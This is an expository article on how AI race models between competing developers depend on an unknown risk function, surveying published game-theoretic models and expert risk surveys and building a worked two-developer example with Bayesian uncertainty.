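# Unknown and ambiguous risk functions in AI race models

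## Why race models need a risk function, and why nobody knows it

An AI race model is a mathematical description of several developers, either companies or states, who all want to be first to build a powerful AI system and can each go faster by taking less care. Economists and AI safety researchers use these models to work out how much care developers take when they compete, and how that would change with, for example, fewer competitors or more openness between them. To do this, they need a risk function, which gives the probability of disaster for each level of safety effort. Safety effort is the share of a developer's resources, from 0 to 1, that goes to safety instead of speed. In nearly every published race model, the modellers choose the risk function themselves and assume that the developers know it exactly, although real developers don't know theirs.

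### The race as a game

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that came out as a journal article in 2016. It describes n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

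The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a rival's safe win is as good for the team as its own, and when e = 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

The race is a contest, meaning a game in which each player's chance of winning a prize rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals' effort. Armstrong and colleagues look for its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s times e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it is now less safe by ε, for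 an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so this is the equilibrium level, capped at 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles at s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each would settle at s = 1/5 and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. Two teams with half the enmity would take every precaution.

All of this depends on the term 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues write that they "simply assume" a definite probability of disaster that rises as a team skimps on safety, and they don't estimate it.

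If s is defined as the chance of survival, so that s = 0.7 means whatever amount of care gives a 70 percent chance, the formula is true by definition, but the assumption moves into the score c − s, where every extra point of survival reduces speed by the same amount. A modeller has to know that exchange rate, and the outcome is very sensitive to it. Suppose the probability of survival were s² instead of s, with everything else unchanged. Survival is now less likely at every level of care between none and total safety. Yet with two teams, full enmity and μ = 1 (a case Armstrong and colleagues do not consider), both teams choose s = 1 and there is no disaster. A team that trims care by ε now loses sε in expected payoff and gains only s²ε, so at any s below 1 it does better to add care. The more dangerous technology therefore produces the safer race, and a modeller who picks the wrong curve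 can misjudge both the size of the danger and which of two technologies to worry about.

### An assumption that stayed

Later modellers have mostly kept a linear risk function or something close to it. *To regulate or not* (2019), a study of when developers behave safely or unsafely, also assumes that the chance of a setback rises linearly with how often a developer ignores precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries weighing a moratorium on superintelligence. The winner avoids catastrophe with probability s, as in the 2013 model, and the paper's numerical work sets s at 0.85 for any country that races. Experimenters who ran the race in the laboratory also had to choose the risk rule themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe move paid the player more and moved the player ahead faster, but increased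 that player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that risk is linear but still assumes that the firms know the risk function. Two firms advance a technology until they decide to stop, and the hazard rate rises as the leading firm gets further. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. (A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to roughly an 11 percent chance of disaster.) Fudenberg and Koh state that the hazard "is a known function of the firms' technology levels". In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate and the hazard grows with the distance by which the leading firm has overshot it, so the function has a different shape, but the firms again take it as given.

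The uncertainty in these models is mostly developers' uncertainty about one another. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster in the first case and 67 percent in the other two, so information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms may be slow to notice that a rival has stopped, and may suspect that the rival is a type that never stops. In both papers, developers know the function that gives the probability of disaster, even if they know nothing about each other.

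Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, have gone furthest in this direction. Their players are two states racing for a dangerous military technology. Capabilities again come from a distribution that both states know, and a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety investment. What they change is the step from performance to victory. In the 2013 model the best score wins for certain. Here state i wins with probability

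exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

where m measures the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1 a lead of 0.1 in performance gives the leader about a 52 percent chance of winning; at m = 50 the same lead gives 99 percent. More decisive races are more dangerous over most of the range, since a small cut in safety then buys a large gain in the odds.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and race less hard, or find that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. A race in which a state does not know even its own capability is at least as safe as one with private knowledge. They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions affect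 the risk. If the loser's tests can cause the disaster too, part of the benefit of each state's safety effort goes to the other, so both put less into it.

In most of this work, the probability of disaster is still one minus the winner's safety investment. Assuming a known formula fits poorly with one of the paper's historical examples. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the US government to delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the Trinity test. Emery-Xu and colleagues model the kind of ignorance the US had about Germany's progress, whereas Teller was worried because he didn't know the risk function.

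### How far apart the estimates are

Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, which suggests that nobody knows its risk function. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and that the middle 90 percent of them ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers cluster around 10 percent. This clustering should not be read as a consensus among experts because, as Kauk points out, the models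 probably echo what people have written, including published expert polls.

The survey is three years old, which is a long time in this field. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed an expert panel in May and June 2026 about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. A much higher figure has become a common input to 2026 models. It comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which a full-speed run from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group offers this figure "for the sake of example"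 and says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Takeover during an 18-month sprint is a different event from mass death by 2100, and the 75 percent figure is conditional on a sprint happening. But even researchers who answered the same question gave estimates ranging from 0 to 70 percent.

The disagreement also seems to persist after people hear each other's arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither had materially changed the other's views. *Robust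 Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites an earlier report on the tournament, in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of the worst risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100.

Settling the disagreement would still not give a race model its risk function. A survey answer is a single number, averaged over whatever amount of safety effort the respondent expects the world to make. A risk function has to give a number for every amount, including amounts that nobody will choose, because a developer deciding whether to cut corners compares the danger at one level of effort with the danger at the next.

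Very little published evidence gives even two points on the curve. The AI Futures Project gives a second one: the 75 percent falls to around 40 if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study with 272 experts, also compares risk under two levels of safety effort. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as over a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars of losses. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent. This suggests that experts expect safety measures to reduce risk a good deal, but the count doesn't show how steep the curve is, because a risk that falls from 11 percent to 9 drops out just like one that falls from 60 to 1.

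### Three things to be ignorant of

"Nobody knows the risk function" runs together several kinds of ignorance, and they need not push a developer the same way.

The danger level is how large the risk is when nobody makes any safety effort. Most public argument about AI catastrophe is at least partly about the danger level, since it concerns whether advanced systems would be dangerous by default.

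Productivity is how fast safety effort reduces risk. Two developers might both put the chance of disaster at 40 percent with present precautions, while one thinks it would be 75 percent with none and the other thinks 45. A survey that asked only about present precautions would show them agreeing. Yet the first has good reason to spend on safety, while the second believes that present precautions barely reduce the risk and may well prefer speed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats productivity as the central unknown and notes that nobody has measured it "in units of hazard". Gan gets a figure by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's example. If a year's pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to 40, then a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan says that equating the capped regime with a year's pause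 is a modelling assumption and that the resulting numbers are not estimates. The best available value for productivity is therefore calculated from two illustrative judgements, and the people who made them say they are unsure of both.

A third unknown is the location of any danger threshold. A technology might be harmless up to some level of capability and ruinous just beyond it, without anyone knowing where that level is. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their hazard rate can be interpreted this way, as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. If the hazard rate is constant, for example, the threshold follows an exponential distribution, so safe progress so far is no evidence about the risk of the next step.

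Their firms do not know where the threshold is, but they know the exact odds for every place it could be, just as a roulette player can compute the chance of each number without knowing where the ball will land.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists call the roulette player's situation risk, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown too. The economist Frank Knight drew a slightly different distinction in 1921, between "risk" and "uncertainty", though people often credit him with this one, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. By uncertainty, Knight meant the lack of any objective basis for a probability, such as a record of past frequencies. He thought people in that position would still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability.

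*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) made famous a thought experiment that can test whether they do. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are an unknown mix of black and yellow, with anywhere from 0 to 60 black. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $100 if the ball is a winning colour.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
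| B | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically choose A, a bet on red, over B, a bet on black, but choose D, a bet on black or yellow, over C, a bet on red or yellow. Each choice looks sensible, but no single set of probabilities can justify both. Someone who prefers A to B on the odds must think red is more likely than black. Red or yellow must then be more likely than black or yellow, so the same person should prefer C to D. The odds are known for both A and D, and the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, other things being equal, is called ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi report that experimenters have confirmed the pattern.

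It is debatable whether such people are making a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice imply that a rational person acts as if they had assigned definite probabilities to outcomes, and Ellsberg's bettors violate these axioms. Ellsberg answered that many reasonable people do not want to obey the axioms in cases like this, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they do not expect the worst.

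A developer in a race can face either risk or ambiguity. If it thinks there are two candidate risk functions and gives each an even chance, it faces only risk, because it can average the two curves and treat the result as known. If it can list the candidates but has no defensible weights for them, it faces ambiguity, like someone betting on the color of the 60 black and yellow balls. Expert disagreement alone does not create ambiguity, since a developer could trust its own estimate of 5 percent. But it would need a reason to trust that estimate over an equally informed colleague's 50 percent, and the tournament suggests that more discussion is unlikely to supply one. Unlike a bettor, who cannot change what is in the urn, a developer changes the probability it is unsure about through its safety effort, and so do its rivals through theirs. The urn experiments therefore do not settle whether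 an ambiguity-averse developer would be more or less careful.

### What the models leave out

Some recent papers treat the risk function as unknown, but they model a regulator's uncertainty about it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator doesn't know what a developer will learn about a technology's harms, or how fast, and looks for the rules with the best guaranteed result. Gan's regulator has to promise limits on danger and delay without knowing how productive safety research is, and the rival appears only as a deadline. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator faces several candidate safety technologies without knowing their probabilities, and chooses the rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from an informed choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) brings competing labs back in, but it fixes their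 safety effort and again specifies the hazard.

So some of these models include rivals and others have an unknown risk function, but none has both. As of early December 2026, no published race model appears to include ambiguity-averse developers who choose their own safety effort. Armstrong and colleagues named uncertainty about "the ultimate outcomes" as a possible refinement in a 2013 footnote.

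A race model needs a risk function when teams choose how careful to be, because a team's care changes its odds of surviving if it wins. Teams make that choice in the 2013 model, so the outcome depends on the risk function even though a disaster hits everyone. Omitting the function may be harmless in a model like the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). There, a catastrophe hits winner and loser alike, so it cancels out when each player decides whether to deploy first. The players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be, and it would hardly matter how well they understood it.

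## What determines safety effort when the risk function is known

This section assumes that developers know the risk function exactly, which gives a baseline for seeing what changes when they do not. The worked model used from here on is a race between two such developers. It does not come from any published paper, but most of its parts are standard.

### The worked model

Each developer divides its resources between safety effort s and speed x, where x = 1 − s. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, so developer 1 wins with probability

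x₁ / (x₁ + x₂).

A developer with speed 0.6 beats one with speed 0.4 six times in ten. (Economists know this rule as a simple case of the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock.) Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so everyone survives with probability q(s), where s is the winner's safety effort. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets b, the loser's stake, which lies between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both get 0. Developer 1's expected payoff is therefore

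[x₁ q(s₁) + b x₂ q(s₂)] / (x₁ + x₂).

The loser's stake, b, is the value a team places on losing the race without a disaster, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a disaster) to 1 (as good as winning). It corresponds to 1 − e in the 2013 model, where e is enmity, so b = 0 means full enmity.

Now suppose that both developers make the same effort s, and developer 1 moves a tiny amount ε from speed to safety. Its chance of winning falls by ε/(4(1 − s)). Each win that turns into a loss costs it 1 − b, provided that everyone survives, so the expected cost is ε(1 − b)q(s)/(4(1 − s)). In return, its AI is a little safer in the half of cases where it still wins. If q′(s) is the slope of the survival curve, this is worth εq′(s)/2. Neither developer wants to move when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

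q′(s)/q(s) = (1 − b) / (2(1 − s)).

The left side is the relative slope, the proportional rise in survival probability from a little more safety effort. The right side is the proportional loss from that effort. For example, if b = 0 and both developers are at s = 0.5, one more percentage point of effort lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 49.5, a proportional loss of 1 percent. The effort is worth making only if it raises the survival probability by at least 1 percent of its current value, say from 60 percent to 60.6. The loss grows as s approaches 1, because each further step takes a larger share of the developer's remaining speed.

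With n developers the condition becomes

q′(s)/q(s) = (1 − b)(n − 1) / (n(1 − s)).

The more rivals a developer has, the more safety effort puts it at a disadvantage, but the first few rivals account for most of this effect. The fraction (n − 1)/n is 1/2 for two developers and 4/5 for five, and it never reaches 1.

The relative slope already determined safety effort in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it has to equal en/μ, which doesn't depend on s. Replacing a survival probability of s with s² doubles the relative slope from 1/s to 2/s, which is why the more dangerous technology led to full precautions.

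### A danger that effort cannot reduce

The condition depends on the relative slope q′/q, not on the level of q. Suppose the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that no safety work could prevent. Survival is then half as likely at every level of effort, but q′ is also halved, so the relative slope and the level of effort stay the same. Developers who learn of this risk have no reason to take more care, because more care still raises the chance of survival by the same proportion as before and lowers their chance of winning by the same proportion as before.

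Developers may have a reason not to race. In one of the cases below, each developer's expected payoff is 0.38 of the prize, so competing is worthwhile if it costs 0.25 of the prize, win or lose. If the survival probability were halved, the expected payoff would fall to 0.19, less than the cost of competing, and a developer that expects a rival would do better to stay out.

Deciding how much effort to put into safety requires knowing how much extra effort would reduce the risk, but people often discuss a technology's danger as if it mattered only for deciding whether to go ahead. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, would have stopped the project if the chance of the disaster that Teller feared exceeded about three in a million. The calculated figure came out slightly lower, as Polborn recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Polborn calls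 the precision of that figure "pure fantasy", but even an exact figure would have helped Compton decide only whether to continue. To decide how many more months of checks to do, he would have needed to know how much safer each month made the test.

### Danger and productivity

Numerical examples need a particular risk function. The worked model uses

q(s) = exp(−D exp(−as)),

where D is the danger level and a is the productivity of safety effort. The quantity D exp(−as) is the total hazard that remains after the winner's effort. With no effort it is D, so D = 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster and D = 1.8 means 83 percent. At a = 3, a developer that spends a third of its resources on safety removes about 63 percent of it.

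The relative slope of this function is aD exp(−as). If b = 0, the equilibrium condition is

2aD(1 − s) exp(−as) = 1.

When aD is 1/2 or less, no positive s satisfies it and neither developer makes any effort.

| Danger level D | Productivity a | Disaster with no effort | Equilibrium effort | Disaster at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 63% | 0 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 0.31 | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 63% | 0.42 | 35% |
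| 1 | 3 | 63% | 0.42 | 25% |
| 1 | 6 | 63% | 0.34 | 12% |
| 1.8 | 3 | 83% | 0.54 | 30% |

A higher danger level D raises safety effort, because each unit of effort then removes more hazard. At a = 3, raising D from 1 to 1.8 increases effort from 0.42 to 0.54. Safety work can reduce all of this danger, unlike the danger in the previous example. The extra effort only partly offsets the extra danger. The chance of disaster rises from 25 to 30 percent, whereas it would have risen to 40 percent if effort had stayed at 0.42. In this model, a higher D always makes the race more dangerous overall.

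Under this condition, if an AI built with no precautions had only a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, D would be about 0.05, and productivity would have to be around 10 before either developer made any safety effort. Reducing even this small risk would benefit society, but a developer that considers losing the race as bad as a disaster will not give up any speed to reduce it unless safety work slows it down very little.

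Productivity has a less regular effect. When a is very low, safety work barely changes the risk, so developers don't do any. As a rises, effort reduces risk more effectively and developers do more of it. But when a is very high, a modest effort removes most of the risk, so further effort adds little. At a = 6, an effort of 0.34 already cuts the chance of disaster to 12 percent. Raising effort to 0.42 would increase the probability that a developer's own AI is safe by about 5 percent and reduce its chance of winning by about 6 percent, both in relative terms. Once effort has removed about 63 percent of the risk, further improvements in safety techniques lead developers to put less effort into safety, although the race still becomes safer overall.

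Two developers that agree on D could therefore rationally choose safety efforts of 0 and 0.42 because one thinks a is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 3. Developers could also choose the same effort, 0.42, while disagreeing about whether the chance of disaster in the race is 25 or 35 percent.

### When greater danger slows a race

Published models conflict on how a greater known danger affects safety effort, partly because "greater danger" means a more likely disaster in some papers and a more harmful one in others. The effect also depends on whether a developer that holds back lowers the risk it faces, or a rival will impose the same risk anyway.

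*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that advance until they stop for good. In this model, holding back is effective. Each further step raises a firm's profits by some proportion but exposes everything it has to the hazard rate, which is the proportional loss of survival probability per unit of progress. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues only while the proportional gain exceeds the hazard rate. This is close to the rule in the worked model, because the hazard rate is itself a relative slope.

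A higher hazard therefore stops the firms earlier. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's prize grows with its technology at a rate of 0.3, and when the firms are level, competition for market share adds 0.5 to the incentive to continue. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. The formulas then imply that the leading firm stops somewhere between times 1.9 and 3.5. If the hazard starts at 0.4 instead, the range is 0.9 to 1.7, and if it starts at 0.8 the firms never begin. (The earlier date in each range is when a firm with no active rival would stop, and the later date is the furthest that competition can push the pair.)

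These results assume that each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival kept raising the risk for both, so the prospect of the rival eventually stopping too is not enough reason to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Each firm can advance at any speed up to 1, while the safety threshold rises at a speed g below 1. Each unit of a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. The paper compares racing, in which firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they eventually move together along the safety threshold and face no hazard.

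The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safe level exactly as valuable as it is under the real, rising one. It has two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. Racing adds 1 − g to the speed of both firms and so adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each one's profits. At such a low hazard they would choose to race even if they could decide together.
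- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms are better off pacing, but neither can bring it about alone if the other is going to race whatever happens.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing at every opportunity is not. A firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never will.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider an effective hazard of 0.9, with one firm starting slightly ahead at the safe level. If its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing immediately. This small difference is enough to keep the race going at a hazard where both firms would prefer to pace.

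High hazard may not rule out racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety. Systems above the safe level stay dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up means a long exposure to the hazard, and the leader may prefer to keep racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's capability affects the hazard. If a firm that is level with a racing rival slows down, the rival becomes the leader and the immediate risk stays the same. Slowing down can still help, because the rival then controls the hazard and has its own reasons to avoid disaster, but the rival has to notice the slowdown. When Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms see each other's progress only after a delay, joint racing is again an equilibrium at any hazard. (This result uses a weaker test of equilibrium, which doesn't require a firm's planned reactions to be in its own interest.) Without the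 delay, high danger slows the race because firms can see each other's progress and respond, which the one-shot worked model doesn't allow.

### The most reckless developer

Polborn's model shows that safety effort depends heavily on whose choices create the risk. Players compete in a Tullock contest, as in the worked model, but the player that restrains its technology least determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone. If all the others are as reckless as possible, restraint lowers a player's chance of winning without reducing the risk. Maximum recklessness by everyone is therefore always an equilibrium, no matter how much the players fear a catastrophe.

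Better equilibria can also exist, but only if the survival elasticity is high enough. This elasticity is the percentage fall in survival probability when a player becomes 1 percent more reckless. It is the relative slope in slightly different units, and the requirement that it be high enough is the nearest published counterpart to the worked model's condition.

The two models still differ on the effect of adding competitors. When victory is as far above a safe loss as catastrophe is below it, Polborn's formula (with the contest rule used above) requires an elasticity of at least 0.17 for two players and 0.13 for five, so more players can sustain more restraint. In the worked model the corresponding figures are 0.25 and 0.40, and more developers mean less care.

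In Polborn's model, the first player to go beyond the common level raises its own risk whether it wins or loses. Adding players lowers its chance of winning the prize but doesn't reduce the harm. In the worked model, a developer's carelessness matters only if that developer wins, which is unlikely in a crowded race. Which assumption is better depends on the technology. If an AI can cause a disaster during testing, or if several developers will deploy systems of similar strength, the least careful developer may matter most. If the first system to reach some level of capability determines the outcome, only the winner's care matters.

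### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the most pessimistic result. The shared harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy first, but it still affects whether deploying is worthwhile.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, and there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is safe. Deploying first is better than following once the prize exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25. But if ruin costs 10, deploying has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds (1 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75. The paper's "suicide region" is the range of prizes between these two figures, where players deploy at an expected loss. If ruin costs 20, the upper figure rises to 6.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25, so players start racing at the same prize, but racing is jointly irrational over a wider range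 of prizes.

The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back keeps the peace and survives. In this example, the prize would then have to reach 3.75 to justify a first strike, or 6.25 if war were twice as damaging. Deterrence works because restraint by one side avoids the catastrophe, whereas in the paper's model of the AI race, the rival deploys even if the other side holds back.

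This result concerns the cost of ruin, and raising the probability of ruin has a different effect, even in the same model. If the chance of safety drops from 80 to 40 percent, players wait until the prize reaches 2.5 instead of 1.25, because the winner is less likely to enjoy it. If ruin costs 10, the break-even prize rises from 3.75 to 17.5, so the suicide region still widens.

The cancellation also requires that players can affect safety only through the deployment date. In the model, the chance of a safe AI rises with the time spent on research before deployment and is the same whichever player deploys. Developers in the worked model choose how careful to be, and they take more care when a disaster would be worse. Suppose winning is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −C. On the worked model's scale, this makes the loser's stake C/(1 + C). At D = 1 and a = 3, effort is 0.42 when C =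 0, 0.56 when C = 1 and 0.81 when C = 9, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 to 17 to 8 percent. The disaster still harms everyone equally, but the harm no longer cancels because a developer's own effort changes how likely it is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar conclusion using a cruder choice, in which each of two countries either pauses or races at a fixed 15 percent risk. If losing control would do enough harm, both countries do best to pause. If it would do less harm, the result depends on how close the race is. Countries that are nearly level tend to race. When one has a clear lead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other races to try to overtake it. In some cases, each country would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

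However, giving players some influence over safety doesn't always help. The suicide region paper considers players who each believe their own AI would be safer than the rival's. If a player thinks its own chance of safety is 80 percent and its rival's is 70, and ruin means a loss of 5, it will deploy once the prize exceeds 0.63, half the original threshold of 1.25. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes such a player more eager to be the one in charge. This effect doesn't appear in the worked model because its two developers are identical and end up equally careful.

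### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where firms do choose between speed and safety. Below a critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), and above it firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would also affect firms that had stayed out, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

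Two developers are enough to produce this in the worked model. Let D = 1, a = 1 and C = 1, so that a disaster is as bad as winning is good. Each developer chooses an effort of 0.56, the chance of disaster is 43 percent, and each has an expected payoff of −0.15. Both would be better off if nobody built the technology. Yet a developer that withdrew would do worse, with an expected payoff of −0.31. Its rival would have no competitor and could take almost every precaution, but safety work is so unproductive here that the chance of disaster would still be 31 percent. The developer that withdrew would bear that risk with no chance of the prize.

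This is why the level of danger is a poor guide to behaviour even when a developer is deciding whether to enter the race, the one decision where it matters. The danger determines whether the race is worth having, but a developer can only decide whether to join a race that will probably happen without it. In the earlier example, a developer stayed out because survival was too unlikely, but that result depended on a loss it could avoid by not competing, and no developer can avoid a shared catastrophe that way.

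Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety. Limits on computing power, one of the main policy proposals for slowing AI, could therefore make a small industry less safe.

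### A calibration at 25 and 75 percent

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* numerically models a race among three labs. Full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in the main case and a 25 percent chance in the milder one. Labs choose how much of their computing power goes to capability research, while the share for safety research stays at 5 percent.

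Gan's central quantity is the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A lab keeps delaying until this value falls to a hurdle, and competition raises the hurdle. Labs that followed a common rule would accept a month of delay worth at least 0.25 percent, which is enough to make up for the later payoff. A racing lab in the main case requires 8.3 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and a smaller part arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds.

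With competition held fixed, Gan's labs respond to danger in the same direction as the developers in the worked model, going faster when the danger is milder. They put 50 percent of their computing power into research in both the main case and the milder one because Gan assumes this figure and works out how fierce the contest must be to produce it. At that speed, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent in the main case and 1.7 percent in the milder one, so Gan's calibration gives the milder case a much weaker contest. If the contest stayed as fierce as in the main case, a lab in the milder case would still require 8.3 percent to accept a month of delay, but the month would be worth only 1.7 percent, so the lab would gain by going faster.

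The comparison shows that coordination helps much more when the danger is high. A common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 percent in the main case and from 25 to about 4 percent in the milder one. In both cases, the labs would slow down greatly, using less than 1 percent of their computing power for research.

Gan also varies how much each month of safety research achieves, this time without adjusting the contest, and the result closely parallels the worked model's rise and fall. When safety research is three quarters as productive as in the main case, the labs race at the maximum possible speed, with 95 percent of their computing power in research. At the main case's productivity, they use 50 percent. At 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times that productivity, they speed up again, to 61, 78 and 95 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls throughout, from 89 percent to 44 percent,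 but at the higher productivity levels the labs' faster pace cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. Gan's explanation, which also fits the worked model, is that more productive research removes more of the remaining hazard each month but leaves less hazard to remove.

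## Developers who assign probabilities to the possible risk functions

A developer that doesn't know the risk function can list the candidates and give each one a probability. Economists call the developer Bayesian if it then chooses the effort with the highest expected payoff and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. An unknown risk function is only a small complication for a Bayesian, because the developer faces risk and not ambiguity. Bayesian behavior is the benchmark for studying ambiguity because ambiguity aversion shows up only as a departure from it.

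### Which slopes count

In the worked model, payoffs depend on the risk function only through the survival probability. A Bayesian therefore replaces q(s) with its average over the candidates,

Q(s) = p₁q₁(s) + p₂q₂(s) + …,

where pᵢ is the prior probability of candidate i, meaning its probability before any evidence from the race. The equilibrium condition keeps its form, with Q′/Q on the left. But the relative slope of the average curve is not the plain average of the candidates' relative slopes. It is

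Q′/Q = w₁(q₁′/q₁) + w₂(q₂′/q₂) + …, where wᵢ = pᵢqᵢ/Q.

Each candidate risk function counts in proportion to its prior probability times its survival probability, because a developer trades some chance of winning for safety, and winning is worth something only if there is no disaster. If a candidate makes disaster nearly certain, the developer will almost never collect a prize under it, so the lower chance of winning from going slower hardly matters under that candidate.

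Suppose a = 3, b = 0, and both developers think that the danger level D is either 0.2 or 1.8, with equal odds. Developers who knew that D was 1, the average of the two, would choose an effort of 0.42, but the uncertain developers choose about 0.37. At that effort, the winner's AI is safe with probability 94 percent if D = 0.2 and 55 percent if D = 1.8. The developers weight the two danger levels in proportion to these probabilities, so the weights are 63 and 37 percent instead of 50 and 50. They therefore behave as if they knew that D was 0.79, the weighted average.

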